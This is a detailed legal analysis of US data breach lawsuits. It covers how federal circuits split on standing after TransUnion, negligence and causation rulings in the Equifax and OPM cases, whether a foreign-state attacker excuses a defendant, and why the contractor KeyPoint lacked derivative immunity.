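Breach victims do not fit neatly into either of Kavanaugh's groups. As with the 1,853, a stranger has their information, but the company did not send it to him, and he may never show it to anyone else. The federal appeals courts, called circuits and mostly numbered by region, disagree about which group the victims are closer to.

The Second Circuit, in New York, treated a data breach victim more like the 1,853 class members who could sue for damages in *TransUnion*. Hackers obtained Nancy Bohnak's name and Social Security number in 2021 from the systems of her former employer, Marsh & McLennan, an insurance broking and consulting group. Although she did not allege that anyone had misused them, the court held in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023) that she could seek damages. It reasoned that exposing such data to an unauthorised person was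 similar enough to publicising someone's private affairs, a traditional ground for a lawsuit.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbours, used the same comparison two years later but required actual publicity. Hackers had taken nearly 3 million driver's licence numbers from Elephant, a car and home insurer, in the spring of 2022. Elephant's online quotation form filled in a person's licence number after a user entered details such as the person's name, address and birth date, and the plaintiffs alleged that the hackers had entered other people's details. Two of the four named plaintiffs, Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes, later found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. The other two, Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, knew only that the hackers had theirs.

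In *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Judge Richardson (2025) allowed Cardenas and Holmes, whose driver's license numbers were listed on the dark web, to claim damages, and dismissed the other two plaintiffs. He explained that the law on publicising private information protects people from having it released to the public at large, but does not cover information shared within a small group. Anyone with some computer skills can look at a dark web listing, and he did not think it mattered that they might have to pay. He found no publicity where only the hackers had the number.

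Elephant objected that it had been hacked and had not disclosed anything itself. Richardson replied that standing depends on the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered, whoever caused it. A person trapped in a storage closet loses that time whether or not anyone meant to trap them. Whether Elephant was to blame would matter later, when the court considered liability. This part of the ruling would help people whose data is stolen from any hacked organisation, because the organisation could not defeat standing merely by pointing out that the thief had published the data.

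Richardson also disagreed with the Seventh Circuit, which had dismissed a nearly identical case against another insurer in *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity* (2023). That court thought a licence number was neutral information, unlike the embarrassing details that privacy law traditionally protects. Richardson noted that it had also implied that publishing Social Security numbers would be an injury, even though they aren't embarrassing either. Lawfare describes his approach as broadening standing. It does for people whose ordinary data ends up on the dark web, but it is stricter than the Second Circuit's for people whose data stays with the thief.

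An employee of AmeriBen, a health plan administrator, accidentally emailed members' names, claim numbers, treatment dates and bills to other members. *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* (Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer, 2026) explains that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, compared this to a breach of confidence, the betrayal of an entrusted secret, which does not require publicity. The judges in the case, *Black v. IEC Group*, also relied on AmeriBen's alleged promises to protect the information and on the federal health privacy statute, which shows that Congress takes such disclosures seriously. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says AmeriBen Data Breach Enough To Allege Injury*, it did not matter that the information might seem "mundane".

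It is unclear how far *Black* helps the victims of hackers. AmeriBen itself sent the spreadsheet, whereas a hacked company has the data stolen from it, which is less of a betrayal. Elbert and colleagues also note that the judges did not decide whether plaintiffs can sue when a hacker gets into a system but nobody can show that the hacker viewed or took their data. They add that other appeals courts have questioned the comparison with breach of confidence.

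### Risk plus something else

Most breach victims also argue that they face a risk of fraud, and several courts still accept this argument if the plaintiff has suffered some other harm as well. Two months before *TransUnion*, the Second Circuit said in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* that courts should consider whether a thief had targeted the data, whether anyone had already misused any of it, and whether it was sensitive enough to be useful for fraud. The plaintiffs in that case lost because their employer had emailed their details to its own staff by mistake and nobody had misused them. Since *TransUnion*, judges have also asked whether the risk has already caused the plaintiff to lose money or time, or suffer distress.

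Jennifer Clemens could meet all these tests even though she had suffered no fraud. She had worked for ExecuPharm, a contractor to the drug industry. A ransomware gang stole employees' Social Security numbers, bank details and passport numbers, then posted them on the dark web. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit held that a substantial risk of identity theft can support a claim for damages if it has already caused the plaintiff other harm, such as distress or the cost of protecting herself. Kavanaugh's opinion in *TransUnion* had left room for such claims but had not decided whether distress was enough.

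The First Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy*. The home delivery pharmacy had exposed the data of more than 75,000 patients in 2021, and the claims ranged from negligence to invasion of privacy, according to Orrick's *1st Circuit confirms standing for data breach victims* (2023). Someone had filed a false tax return in Alexsis Webb's name, and the court found that enough for her to sue. The other named plaintiff, Marsclette Charley, had suffered no fraud but had spent time checking her accounts. The court let her sue too, because the hackers had deliberately targeted sensitive data and someone had apparently already misused Webb's.

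Trial judges in New England have since disagreed about people in Charley's position. JD Supra's *Two Years After Webb* lists four decisions in which lost time was enough for standing, including one about a breach at the password manager LastPass. But Constangy's *“Cognizable damage” required for data breach claims, MA appeals court says* reports that a federal court in 2025 knew of no breach case in the First Circuit where a plaintiff had established standing without some actual misuse of the data. Constangy is a law firm that defends companies in these cases, so it has an interest in the stricter reading.

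In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, misuse of the stolen data is close to a requirement, though the court defines misuse broadly. In 2018, hackers stole payment card details from customers of Chili's restaurants and put them up for sale on the dark web. In *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International* (2023), a case against the chain's owner, the court held that the sale listing was itself misuse and therefore an injury. Only one of the three named plaintiffs could sue on this basis, because the other two had eaten at Chili's outside the dates when the hackers were collecting cards at those restaurants and so could not trace their injuries to the breach.

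The Fourth Circuit rarely lets people sue over a risk of future harm. In 2017, in the case about the veterans' hospital laptop, it decided that a 33 percent chance of identity theft "falls far short" of a substantial risk. In the Elephant case, Richardson worked through what would have to happen before anyone impersonated Cardenas or Holmes. A criminal would have to get that particular licence number from the dark web, combine it with personal details from other sources, and use it before the number changed. These probabilities multiply, so if each step had a 60 percent chance, the chance of all three would be about 22 percent, well short of a substantial risk. Cardenas and Holmes could therefore sue over the listing they had found, but not over the fraud it might lead to.

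Richardson criticised the other appeals courts for never going through the steps in this way. The objection is reasonable, since those courts tend to list circumstances that make fraud more likely without estimating how likely it is. But his own threshold is odd. If a third of OPM's 21.5 million victims were going to suffer identity theft, under the 2017 ruling none of those seven million-plus people could sue in the Fourth Circuit until it happened. He said in a footnote that a graver harm might need a lower probability, but he did not decide the point.

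The time Bias and Shaw had spent checking their accounts did not give them standing either. *Clapper* had already held that people cannot create standing by spending money on a remote danger, and Richardson thought the same must be true of spending time. He treated distress the same way, because any plaintiff can allege it and a defendant can seldom disprove it. He held that neither lost time nor distress is enough unless the feared harm is imminent, and did not decide whether either is a concrete injury.

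None of the four could seek an injunction ordering Elephant to improve its security either. They had not shown that hackers were likely to attack the company again, or to take these plaintiffs' data if they did. Kavanaugh had suggested injunctions as the proper remedy for people at risk, but this requirement makes them hard to get after a breach, because the data is already gone and the plaintiffs must show that a second theft is likely.

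### Tracing the fraud to the breach

A person who has already suffered fraud has a clear injury, but must still connect it to the breach they are suing over. Betzaida Santos Pagán was a former patient of Bayamón Medical Center, a Puerto Rico hospital where a 2019 ransomware attack affected 522,493 patients. She discovered that someone had opened a mobile phone account in her name, and she spent about $800 repairing her credit score. Judge Montecalvo (2026), in *Santos-Pagán v. Bayamon Medical Center*, agreed in June 2026 that this was an injury but upheld the dismissal of her case.

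Santos Pagán did not say when the phone account was opened, and she seemed to have found it more than four years after the attack, whereas Webb's false tax return came about a year after her breach. Santos Pagán also did not say, as Webb had, that she was careful with her personal information, which would have made it less likely that the thief got it elsewhere. Nor did she explain whether the hospital even held the details needed to open a phone account. Montecalvo wrote that not every complaint must contain these particular allegations, but Santos Pagán's offered nothing else to make the link between the attack and the account plausible.

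This is similar to what Judge Jackson required of OPM's victims in 2017. But courts disagree about when to apply such a test. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) contrasts the ruling with one in Michigan, where a judge found that the plaintiffs had shown enough of a link for standing but then dismissed their case for failing to allege causation properly.

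### Where the courts stood at the end of 2026

Almost every appeals court would let a victim sue after identity theft that plausibly came from the breach. Most would also let people sue if criminals had offered their Social Security numbers for sale. The courts differ most when only the thief is known to have the data. The Second Circuit lets these victims claim damages if the data is sensitive, and the Ninth may do so if the breached organisation promised to keep it confidential. The First and Third may allow such claims when the risk is substantial and has already caused the victim some loss, though the leading case in each circuit involved some misuse of the data. The Fourth and Eleventh would usually dismiss such claims. The Seventh and Fourth disagree about whether a driver's licence number is private enough to support a suit.

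The Supreme Court had a chance to settle some of this in 2026. Elephant asked it to review Richardson's ruling, arguing that the lower courts "have yet to settle on a consistent standard", according to Mealey's *Insurer Urges High Court To Resolve Circuit Split Over Data Breach Standing* (2026). But the parties settled, and in May the Court dismissed the petition at their joint request, leaving the ruling in place, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026). For now, whether a court hears a case can depend on where the victim sues. Meal argues in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* that appeals courts have repeatedly misapplied *TransUnion* to cyberattacks and that the justices should correct them.

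### Equifax under the new rule

The Eleventh Circuit approved the Equifax settlement on 3 June 2021, 22 days before the Supreme Court decided *TransUnion*. Some class members had appealed against the deal, and the judges had to confirm that the named plaintiffs had standing before they could approve it. They readily found that the plaintiffs did. Some plaintiffs said they had already suffered identity theft. The judges found that the others faced a substantial risk of it because the thieves had taken so much sensitive data, including Social Security numbers, which criminals can use for years.

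The plaintiffs who had suffered fraud would probably still have standing if they could trace it to Equifax. Tracing it would be harder than it was for Webb, because so many companies have lost Social Security numbers. Plaintiffs who had paid to freeze their credit or monitor their accounts could reasonably argue that the risk was substantial, as the Eleventh Circuit had found, and that the money they spent was the separate harm Kavanaugh required.

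Victims who faced only a risk of misuse would struggle to establish standing, and they probably made up most of the 147 million people affected by the Equifax breach. Under the Eleventh Circuit's precedents, a plaintiff must typically point to specific misuse, such as an offer to sell the data on a dark web marketplace, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In April 2026 a judge in the federal trial court that had handled the Equifax litigation dismissed a case against Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency cash machines. The named plaintiff had not alleged any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That to Establish Article III Standing to Sue*). No sale of the Equifax records has come to light, as one would expect if the Chinese military took them for its own use.

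Equifax's victims could argue that the 2021 ruling is still a precedent and that their data was far more sensitive than a card number. They might win, but Equifax would have a much better reason to fight the case than it did when it settled.

### OPM under the new rule

The OPM appeal looks more vulnerable, because after *TransUnion* a plaintiff who faced only a risk of identity theft could not claim damages. Kelly Flynn would be in a better position because the money she had spent on credit monitoring was a present loss, and the D.C. Circuit had already found her risk of identity theft substantial. She would probably lose in the Fourth Circuit, however.

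The plaintiffs who had suffered fraud would have an injury, but they would have to trace the fraud to the breach, as Jackson had required and the appeals court had not. *Santos-Pagán* suggests that they could plausibly link the breach to a false tax return filed soon after the theft with a Social Security number that OPM held, but not to a fraudulent charge on a debit card whose number OPM never had.

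The standing of employees who feared for their safety or careers would still be in doubt. Under *Clemens*, their distress might count as a present harm, but only if it came from a substantial risk, and they would have to show what a foreign intelligence service was likely to do to them in particular. The National Treasury Employees Union would still have standing, since harms specified in the Constitution can be concrete under *TransUnion*, but it would lose for the same reason as before.

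OPM's victims might now do better to argue that the theft itself injured them. The security clearance forms were at least as private as the medical bills in *Black*, and the Privacy Act restricts what agencies may do with such records, much as the health privacy statute did in that case. If a court accepted the comparison with a breach of confidence, the victims would not have to speculate about the thief's motive. Under *Bohnak*, the theft of their Social Security numbers might be enough to give them standing.

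Under the stricter approach, a defendant is better off if the data was stolen by a careful spy than by a careless criminal. Intelligence services rarely put stolen records up for sale because, as Judge Williams noted in his OPM dissent, doing so could alert the victims. If the spies keep the files to themselves, the victims are in the same position as Bias and Shaw, however sensitive the files are.

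### Can a class include people who were not harmed?

*TransUnion* also affects how many people can recover. Kavanaugh wrote that every class member needs standing to receive individual damages, but he left open in a footnote whether they must all show it before a judge certifies the class. The timing matters because a company facing a certified class of millions has a strong reason to settle, even if many members would receive nothing after a trial.

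In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal courts may certify a damages class that includes uninjured members. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, because they could not use its check-in kiosks, and Labcorp objected that the class included people who had never wanted to use one. After hearing argument, the Court dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding it. Justice Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have held that courts may not certify such a class, and he warned that inflated classes push companies into expensive settlements.

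The Ninth Circuit moved partway towards his view in January 2026, in a case about a firm accused of giving insurers inaccurate reports on consumers. In *Healy v. Milliman*, it held that the unnamed members of a certified damages class must produce evidence of standing at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Class Member Standing in Healy v. Milliman*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Cir. Clarifies Injury Standard in Class-Wide Damages Suits* (2026), they do not need direct evidence that each member was injured, so a plaintiff can ask a jury to infer injury.

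The kind of injury strongly affects how easily breach victims can sue as a class. If a gang publishes a whole database, one piece of evidence can show that everyone in it was harmed. A broken promise of security may also affect every customer, as the trial judge held in the CareFirst case. Fraud and the cost of credit monitoring vary from person to person, and lawyers cannot easily prove them for 21.5 million people. So plaintiffs with these losses, whose own standing is safest, may be the hardest to build a large class around.

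### Suing in state court

The Supreme Court's rule binds only federal courts. Negligence and breach of contract, the usual claims in data breach cases, come from state law, and a state court can hear them under its own test for who may sue. In his *TransUnion* dissent, Justice Thomas suggested that the company's victory might prove "pyrrhic" because consumers could take the same claims to state courts and defendants would be unable to move them to federal court.

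Companies usually prefer to defend large class actions in federal court, and a federal statute often lets them move such cases there from state court. But if the company then persuades the federal judge that the plaintiffs lack standing, the judge has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. A defendant may therefore have to choose between staying in federal court and making its best argument for ending the case early. Victims of the OPM breach could not sue the agency itself in state court, because the Privacy Act directs claims against the government to the federal courts.

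Plaintiffs do not always fare better in state courts. Ramon Cruceta sued his former employer, J.C. Cannistraro, in Massachusetts after a ransomware attack in October 2020 exposed his personal information. He said he was severely distressed because the attackers could see it. The state's Appeals Court ruled against him because he had not alleged any "cognizable damage", such as a loss of money. The employer's law firm, Constangy, reports that courts in other states have reached different conclusions.

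In May 2026 the California Supreme Court held in *J.M. v. Illuminate Education* that people can sue over breaches of their medical records without proving who viewed the information, according to California Courts' *No need to prove health info seen to sue over data breach* (2026). If a foreign intelligence service had the records, that could spare victims from having to prove who viewed them, which only the service would know. The student who brought the case still lost his claim against an educational contractor that had allegedly failed to keep track of his personal information.

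## Is it a defence that the attacker was a foreign state?

No judge in the OPM, Anthem or Equifax litigation excused a defendant because a foreign state had attacked it, but all three cases settled before trial and no judge squarely rejected that defence. The judges in the Equifax and OPM cases came closest when they held that a hacked organisation can be liable for harm that began with somebody else's crime, if it had good reason to expect the crime and did too little to prevent it.

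The main claim against Equifax was negligence under Georgia law. The victims had to show that Equifax owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them a loss. A company attacked by a foreign state could dispute any of these points by arguing that the law doesn't expect a business to defend itself against a foreign military, that reasonable security would not have kept the attackers out, or that the foreign state caused the harm.

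### Whether Equifax had to protect the data at all

Equifax asked the court to dismiss the whole case in June 2018. According to the victims' lawyers' *Class Counsel Declaration ISO Motion for Attorney Fees* (2019), it mainly attacked the negligence claims, arguing among other things that Georgia law recognises no duty to safeguard personal information. Judge Thomas Thrash of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected this argument and let most of the case proceed in *In re Equifax, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019). He called the argument "more than a little cynical" from a company that described itself as a "trusted steward" of consumers' data.

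Thrash relied on a 1982 decision of the Georgia Supreme Court, *Bradley Center v. Wessner*. A patient at a psychiatric hospital had told the staff that he wanted to harm his wife. They gave him a weekend pass anyway, and he got a gun and killed her and a man. The court held that the hospital owed the wife a duty of care, because everyone has a general duty "to all the world" not to create an unreasonable risk of harm. The decision helped Equifax's victims because the hospital, too, was at fault for failing to guard against someone else's crime.

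Thrash had already applied *Wessner* to a breach at Home Depot, and another judge on his court had applied it to a breach at the restaurant chain Arby's. Thrash concluded that a company owes a duty of care if it knows of a foreseeable risk to its data security and fails to take reasonable precautions. He thought that without such a duty, companies that profit from consumers' data could ignore risks they knew about.

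Equifax also invoked the economic loss rule, which varies by state but generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss without injury to a person or property. In Georgia, the rule limits parties to a contract to their remedies under that contract, unless the defendant has breached a duty that the law imposes independently of any contract. Thrash had found such a duty, so he held that the rule did not bar the claims. If a higher court overturned his ruling on duty, Equifax could revive the economic loss argument.

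The victims also claimed negligence per se, which depended less on *Wessner*. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff can use a statute as the standard of care and treat a violation as negligence. Thrash let the victims use the Federal Trade Commission Act. Courts have read the Act's ban on unfair business practices to cover poor data security.

### How McConnell undercut the ruling

Thrash's ruling on duty was in doubt within four months. Equifax had cited a case against the Georgia Department of Labor, where an employee had accidentally emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet containing the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 4,757 people who had applied for unemployment benefits or other services (Justia's *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell*). One of the applicants, Thomas McConnell, sued for negligence. A state appeals court ruled that Georgia law imposed no duty to safeguard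 the information, and the Georgia Supreme Court agreed to review the decision.

Equifax asked Thrash to wait for the outcome, but he declined. He wrote that the state's highest court was "very unlikely" to tell hundreds of millions of consumers that a national credit reporting agency had no obligation to protect their data. He also thought the cases differed because McConnell had not alleged that the Department ignored a known security risk, while the complaint against Equifax described years of warnings.

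In May 2019 the Georgia Supreme Court ruled against McConnell, finding that he had not shown a "duty to protect their information against negligent disclosure" (IAPP, *Georgia Supreme Court rules state is not obligated to protect citizens information*). The court also disapproved the passage in *Wessner* about a duty to all the world (Mondaq, *Georgia Supreme Court the State Is Not Its Citizens Data Keeper*). This hurt Equifax's victims because Thrash had based much of his ruling on that passage.

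Lawyers disagreed about how much of the duty survived. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Georgia Supreme Court Adds to Patchwork of State Data Privacy Laws* (2019) read the decision to mean that businesses in Georgia have no duty to safeguard the personal information they collect. That reading goes further than the facts of the case, because the defendant was a state agency whose employee had made a mistake. FBT Gibbons' *Georgia Disallows State-Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data* emphasises that McConnell alleged neither a criminal act nor identity theft resulting directly from the email. Still, Equifax could have argued that if an agency owes nothing when it sends out people's data itself, a company should not owe more when a thief takes it. Thrash would presumably have answered that Equifax had been warned.

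Equifax announced its settlement two months after *McConnell*, so no higher court reviewed the judge's ruling on duty. Georgia law has since moved back towards the victims. In December 2019 the state's Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against Athens Orthopedic Clinic, from which a criminal group called Dark Overlord had stolen the data of 200,000 patients (JURIST, *Georgia Supreme Court rules data-breach victims can sue health clinic*, 2019). The lower court had dismissed the case for lack of a compensable injury, so the decision is less useful on the question of duty. *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023) is more directly relevant. In that case, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia let a former employee sue an airport retailer for negligence after a ransomware attack, holding that *McConnell* did not prevent it from finding a duty where the employer could have foreseen the attack.

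In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the data of about 62,000 employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that UPMC had a duty to use reasonable care because it required employees to hand over the data and then kept it on internet-connected computers. The court held that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty, since UPMC's weak security had allegedly created the opportunity. It also held that the economic loss rule does not bar a negligence claim for financial loss if the duty exists independently of a contract.

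Thrash and the Pennsylvania judges agreed on nearly everything before *McConnell*. After that decision, a victim of the same hack had a much stronger claim in Pennsylvania than in Georgia, whoever the hacker was. The law of its home state may help a company avoid liability more than proof that a foreign government attacked it.

### Whether the thief breaks the chain of causation

Equifax's argument about causation was closer to a defence that the attacker was a foreign state. Equifax told Thrash that an "unidentified third party" had caused the victims' losses. In Georgia, an independent criminal act can relieve a careless defendant of liability, because the law then treats the crime as the cause of the injury. But the defendant is still liable if it had reasonable grounds to expect the crime. To decide this, courts look for similar earlier crimes that would have led a reasonable person to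 take precautions. They have long applied this test to landlords and shopkeepers whose tenants or customers are attacked, and the judge in the Arby's case thought data breaches were much the same.

Thrash found the hack foreseeable on the facts alleged. Equifax had seen breaches at Target, Anthem and Experian, had suffered several of its own, and had ignored experts who warned that its systems were dangerously weak. Juries normally decide foreseeability, but he suggested that a jury might not need to decide it here, because Equifax had so often said in public that criminals wanted its data.

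Equifax then argued that the fraud was a second crime, separate from the hack, and that it could not have foreseen that either. Thrash rejected this too, because Equifax knew that fraud had followed other breaches. Finally, Equifax argued that the victims couldn't show that the fraud came from its breach, when more than 1,500 others had happened in 2017 alone. Thrash left that dispute for a jury. He reasoned that if the number of breaches were a defence, companies would have a "perverse incentive", because none of them would be liable as long as enough breaches occurred. He was quoting a 2017 ruling about Yahoo, which had quoted a 2016 ruling from the Anthem litigation, and the appeals judges in the OPM case cited the same reasoning later in 2019. The judges in those three cases also refused to dismiss victims' claims merely because the fraud might have come from another breach.

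When the court ruled in January 2019, the attackers were still unknown, and the indictment of the four Chinese soldiers was a year away. The indictment probably would not have changed the ruling on the first crime, the theft. Insurance regulators had already linked the Anthem breach to a foreign government, and Anthem was one of the examples that should have put Equifax on notice. Every theft that officials blame on a state makes the next one easier to foresee. The indictment would have mattered more to the second crime, the fraud, because Equifax could plausibly have denied that the People's Liberation Army would commit fraud with Social Security numbers, as ordinary thieves foreseeably would.

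The indictment might also have reduced what Equifax owed. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), a case about an attack on a motel guest, the Georgia Supreme Court held that a jury could divide the fault between the motel and the criminal. Equifax might have asked a jury to assign most of the fault to the Chinese military, from which the victims would probably have collected little or nothing. The Equifax case settled before anyone tested this argument.

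The theft itself was a good defence against one claim. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts when a credit agency may "furnish" a report on a consumer, and the victims argued that Equifax's security was so bad that it had in effect furnished their data to the hackers. Thrash dismissed the claim because "furnish" means hand over, and the hackers had taken the data. The union that sued OPM for violating its members' constitutional right to privacy lost for a similar reason, because the appeals judges thought such a right would at most cover deliberate disclosures. Victims therefore do better under laws that require an organisation to protect data than under laws that forbid it to disclose it.

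### Why OPM's failure could count as willful

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to protect personal records against anticipated threats, but damages are harder to win under it than under negligence law. The agency's failure must be "intentional or willful", which courts have taken to mean something worse than gross negligence. Disorganisation and honest mistakes are not enough. An agency would meet the standard if, for example, it flagrantly disregarded people's rights or acted so badly that anyone in its place should have known it was breaking the law.

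In *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, the appeals judges held in 2019 that the breach victims had alleged enough to meet this standard, writing that OPM had "effectively left the door to its records unlocked". OPM knew it was a target, because hackers had breached it in 2009 and 2012 and it faced at least ten million attempted intrusions a month. Its inspector general had told it about outdated policies, slow patching, weak login checks and poor oversight of contractors. In 2014, when 11 of the 21 systems due for a security review did not get one, the inspector general took the unprecedented step of advising OPM to shut down the systems that lacked valid authorisation, but OPM kept them running.

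OPM might have had a stronger defence at trial than this suggests. One of the unauthorised systems supported about two-thirds of OPM's information technology, so shutting it down could have stopped much of the agency's work. The inspector general had also softened the overall rating of OPM's security management in 2014 because improvements were planned. But at this stage the judges had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations.

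The court's reasoning about willfulness depended on what OPM knew and did before the theft, not on who the hackers were. On causation, the court held that OPM's failures could be a legal cause of the victims' losses, even if not the only one, if those failures created a foreseeable risk of harm "through the hackers' intervention". Even Judge Williams, who thought the thieves were obviously foreign spies, dissented only on standing and otherwise agreed with his colleagues, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*. A later plaintiff could cite the decision as strong support for the view that a state attacker does not excuse an agency that ignored its own auditors. It is not a direct holding on that point, because the OPM plaintiffs had not alleged that a state was responsible.

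The ruling is also easier to apply to a federal agency than to a company, because inspectors general audit agencies every year and publish their findings. Warnings at a private company may be in internal emails that the victims see only if their case survives a motion to dismiss.

### The best case for the defence

Anthem would have had the strongest case of the three for a defence that its attacker was a foreign state. Unlike OPM and Equifax, it had a report from state insurance examiners that was fairly favourable about its security and tentatively linked the attacker to a foreign government. When California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, released the findings in January 2017, he said that insurers and regulators could not stop such attacks by themselves. He wanted the federal government to prevent them and to hold the foreign governments responsible.

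A defendant could make a serious argument that it should not be liable for a foreign state's attack. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a company can take reasonable care and still be breached by an intelligence service with more money, skill and patience than any ordinary thief. The defendant could add that the service would have tried another method if the first had failed, so the victims can't show that better security would have prevented the theft. People also don't normally expect an insurer to defend itself against a foreign power. If courts make it pay anyway, its policyholders may bear the cost of a national security failure, while the state that stole the data pays nothing.

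Anthem does not appear to have asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits on the ground that the attacker was a foreign state. The judge made her main rulings on Anthem's motions to dismiss in 2016, before the regulators published their findings. Anthem agreed to settle in 2017, and no court decided whether a state attacker would have excused the company. The regulators' report was not a court ruling, and a jury could have weighed it against the harsher federal findings.

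The weakness in the argument is that a competent criminal could have used the same methods. The attackers got into Anthem with a phishing email, OPM with a contractor's stolen password, and Equifax through a flaw for which a free patch had been available for more than two months. The Department of Homeland Security had warned about the flaw, and Equifax had circulated the warning internally but had not installed the patch. A defendant can hardly say that no reasonable precaution would have stopped a foreign intelligence service if it left out precautions that would have stopped less skilled attackers.

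The attackers showed more skill once inside, especially in hiding. This skill does not help the defendants much, because reasonable care includes noticing intruders and limiting what they can take. The OPM and Anthem attackers each spent about eleven months inside the networks. Even if a state could eventually have broken into OPM by another route, faster detection might have prevented the theft of many of the 21.5 million background checks. The victims could have claimed for the losses that better monitoring would have prevented, although they would have needed experts to estimate them.

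The defence still has some merit on causation. A plaintiff in Georgia must show that the company's carelessness was more likely than not a cause of the harm. The House committee called the OPM breach preventable, but OPM's lawyers could have quoted more cautious wording from the body of the committee's report. The defence would be strongest for an organisation that had fixed ordinary security weaknesses and lost its data to an attack that its peers could not have stopped either. On the facts alleged, neither Equifax nor OPM fit that description, and whether Anthem did was at least disputed.

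### How a state attacker makes the case harder to prove

A foreign state's involvement can help a defendant even if no court treats it as a defence, because it makes evidence harder to get. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval* (2022) gives the clearest account. In it, the lawyers for OPM's victims asked Judge Jackson in May to approve a $63 million settlement with OPM and KeyPoint, which had by then become Peraton, and explained what might have gone wrong if the case had continued. No court had ruled against the victims on any of these points, and their lawyers had a reason to stress the risks because they needed to persuade Jackson that the settlement was adequate.

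The victims first had to prove that OPM's failures were willful, which OPM denied. They expected the agency to argue that nobody could have prevented such a sophisticated hack. To rebut that, their experts would have needed to study OPM's defences in detail, but only OPM had access to the source code and other technical information.

The government might then have refused to hand over the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of court to protect national security, and sometimes end a case. OPM had already told Jackson that the privilege "would likely be implicated" by any classified information about the breach. The victims' lawyers cited *FBI v. Fazaga*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier. They said it confirmed that a judge may dismiss claims at the outset because of the privilege, and sometimes cannot examine the secret evidence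 even in private.

They also cited *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that neither side can obtain relief if the defendant has a plausible defence that the court cannot hear fully without exposing state secrets. This was a serious danger for OPM's victims. If OPM had argued that the attackers used techniques no agency could have stopped, and that the details were classified, the victims could not have tested the claim. The judge might then have had to end the case without finding out whether it was true, and OPM would have benefited from secrecy that another part of the same government had imposed.

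The lawyers' memorandum suggests that the danger was real but limited. The House committee had published a 231-page report on the breach, and the lawyers acknowledged that it covered many of the key facts they would otherwise have sought from OPM in discovery. The inspector general's audits were also public. A judge would have had trouble treating the absence of two-factor authentication as a state secret after Congress had described it in print. The state secrets privilege threatened the victims' evidence about the attackers more than their evidence about OPM's own mistakes.

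Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so Equifax or Anthem could not have invoked it themselves. The government could still have intervened in a private lawsuit to protect what its intelligence agencies knew about the hackers. A company might welcome this if the evidence would have hurt it, but it might also be unable to prove that a state was responsible because the best evidence was classified.

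The negligence claims against KeyPoint faced different problems. The company had asked Jackson to dismiss them under the economic loss rule, and she had not ruled when the parties settled. She might have dismissed them, because she had held in a 2018 case that someone who suffers only financial loss generally cannot recover it in negligence without a "special relationship" with the defendant. The victims also had to show how the hackers had obtained the KeyPoint login and what would have kept it safe. At a 2016 hearing, KeyPoint's lawyer had pointed out that the complaint did not allege that anyone took the login from KeyPoint itself. The hackers knew how they had obtained it, but a court in Washington cannot make Chinese intelligence officers testify.

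The hardest problem was connecting the spies to the fraud. Criminals had opened accounts and filed tax returns in the victims' names, but nobody knew who they were or where they had got the data. The lawyers wrote that this link was already difficult to prove in an ordinary breach case, and that the attribution of the breach to China, apparently acting for reasons of foreign policy, would have "compounded the risks". They quoted Williams's dissent in support. The victims had needed only a plausible link between the breach and the fraud at the motion to dismiss, but at trial they would have had to persuade a judge that the link probably existed. OPM could have argued that spies had taken the files and ordinary thieves had got the Social Security numbers somewhere else.

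## Why was the contractor KeyPoint not protected by the government's immunity?

KeyPoint was not protected because the government had not told it to secure its logins poorly. A contractor shares the government's immunity from suit, called derivative immunity, only when it does what the government lawfully ordered. Judge Jackson thought in 2017 that KeyPoint qualified, but all three appeals judges disagreed in 2019, including Williams, who agreed with her on most of the standing question.

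The victims had good reason to sue KeyPoint as well as OPM. They could get damages from OPM only under the Privacy Act, which requires both a willful failure and a financial loss. KeyPoint was the only defendant they could sue for ordinary carelessness.

### What the victims accused KeyPoint of

OPM oversaw more than two million background and clearance checks a year, and KeyPoint did investigative fieldwork. Its investigators connected their laptops to OPM's network through an encrypted link to download the material they needed and upload their reports. Even a thief interested only in OPM therefore had a reason to steal a KeyPoint login.

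In April 2015, according to the complaint that Jackson summarised, OPM told more than 48,000 federal employees that the December 2013 breach of KeyPoint's systems might have exposed their information. The victims alleged that KeyPoint lacked the software logs that would have shown malware coming in and data going out. Their lawyers later wrote in the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval* that the hackers got into KeyPoint by using documents they had stolen from OPM a month earlier. If that is right, blame is harder to assign, because OPM's weak security helped the hackers get into KeyPoint before KeyPoint's weak security helped them get back into OPM.

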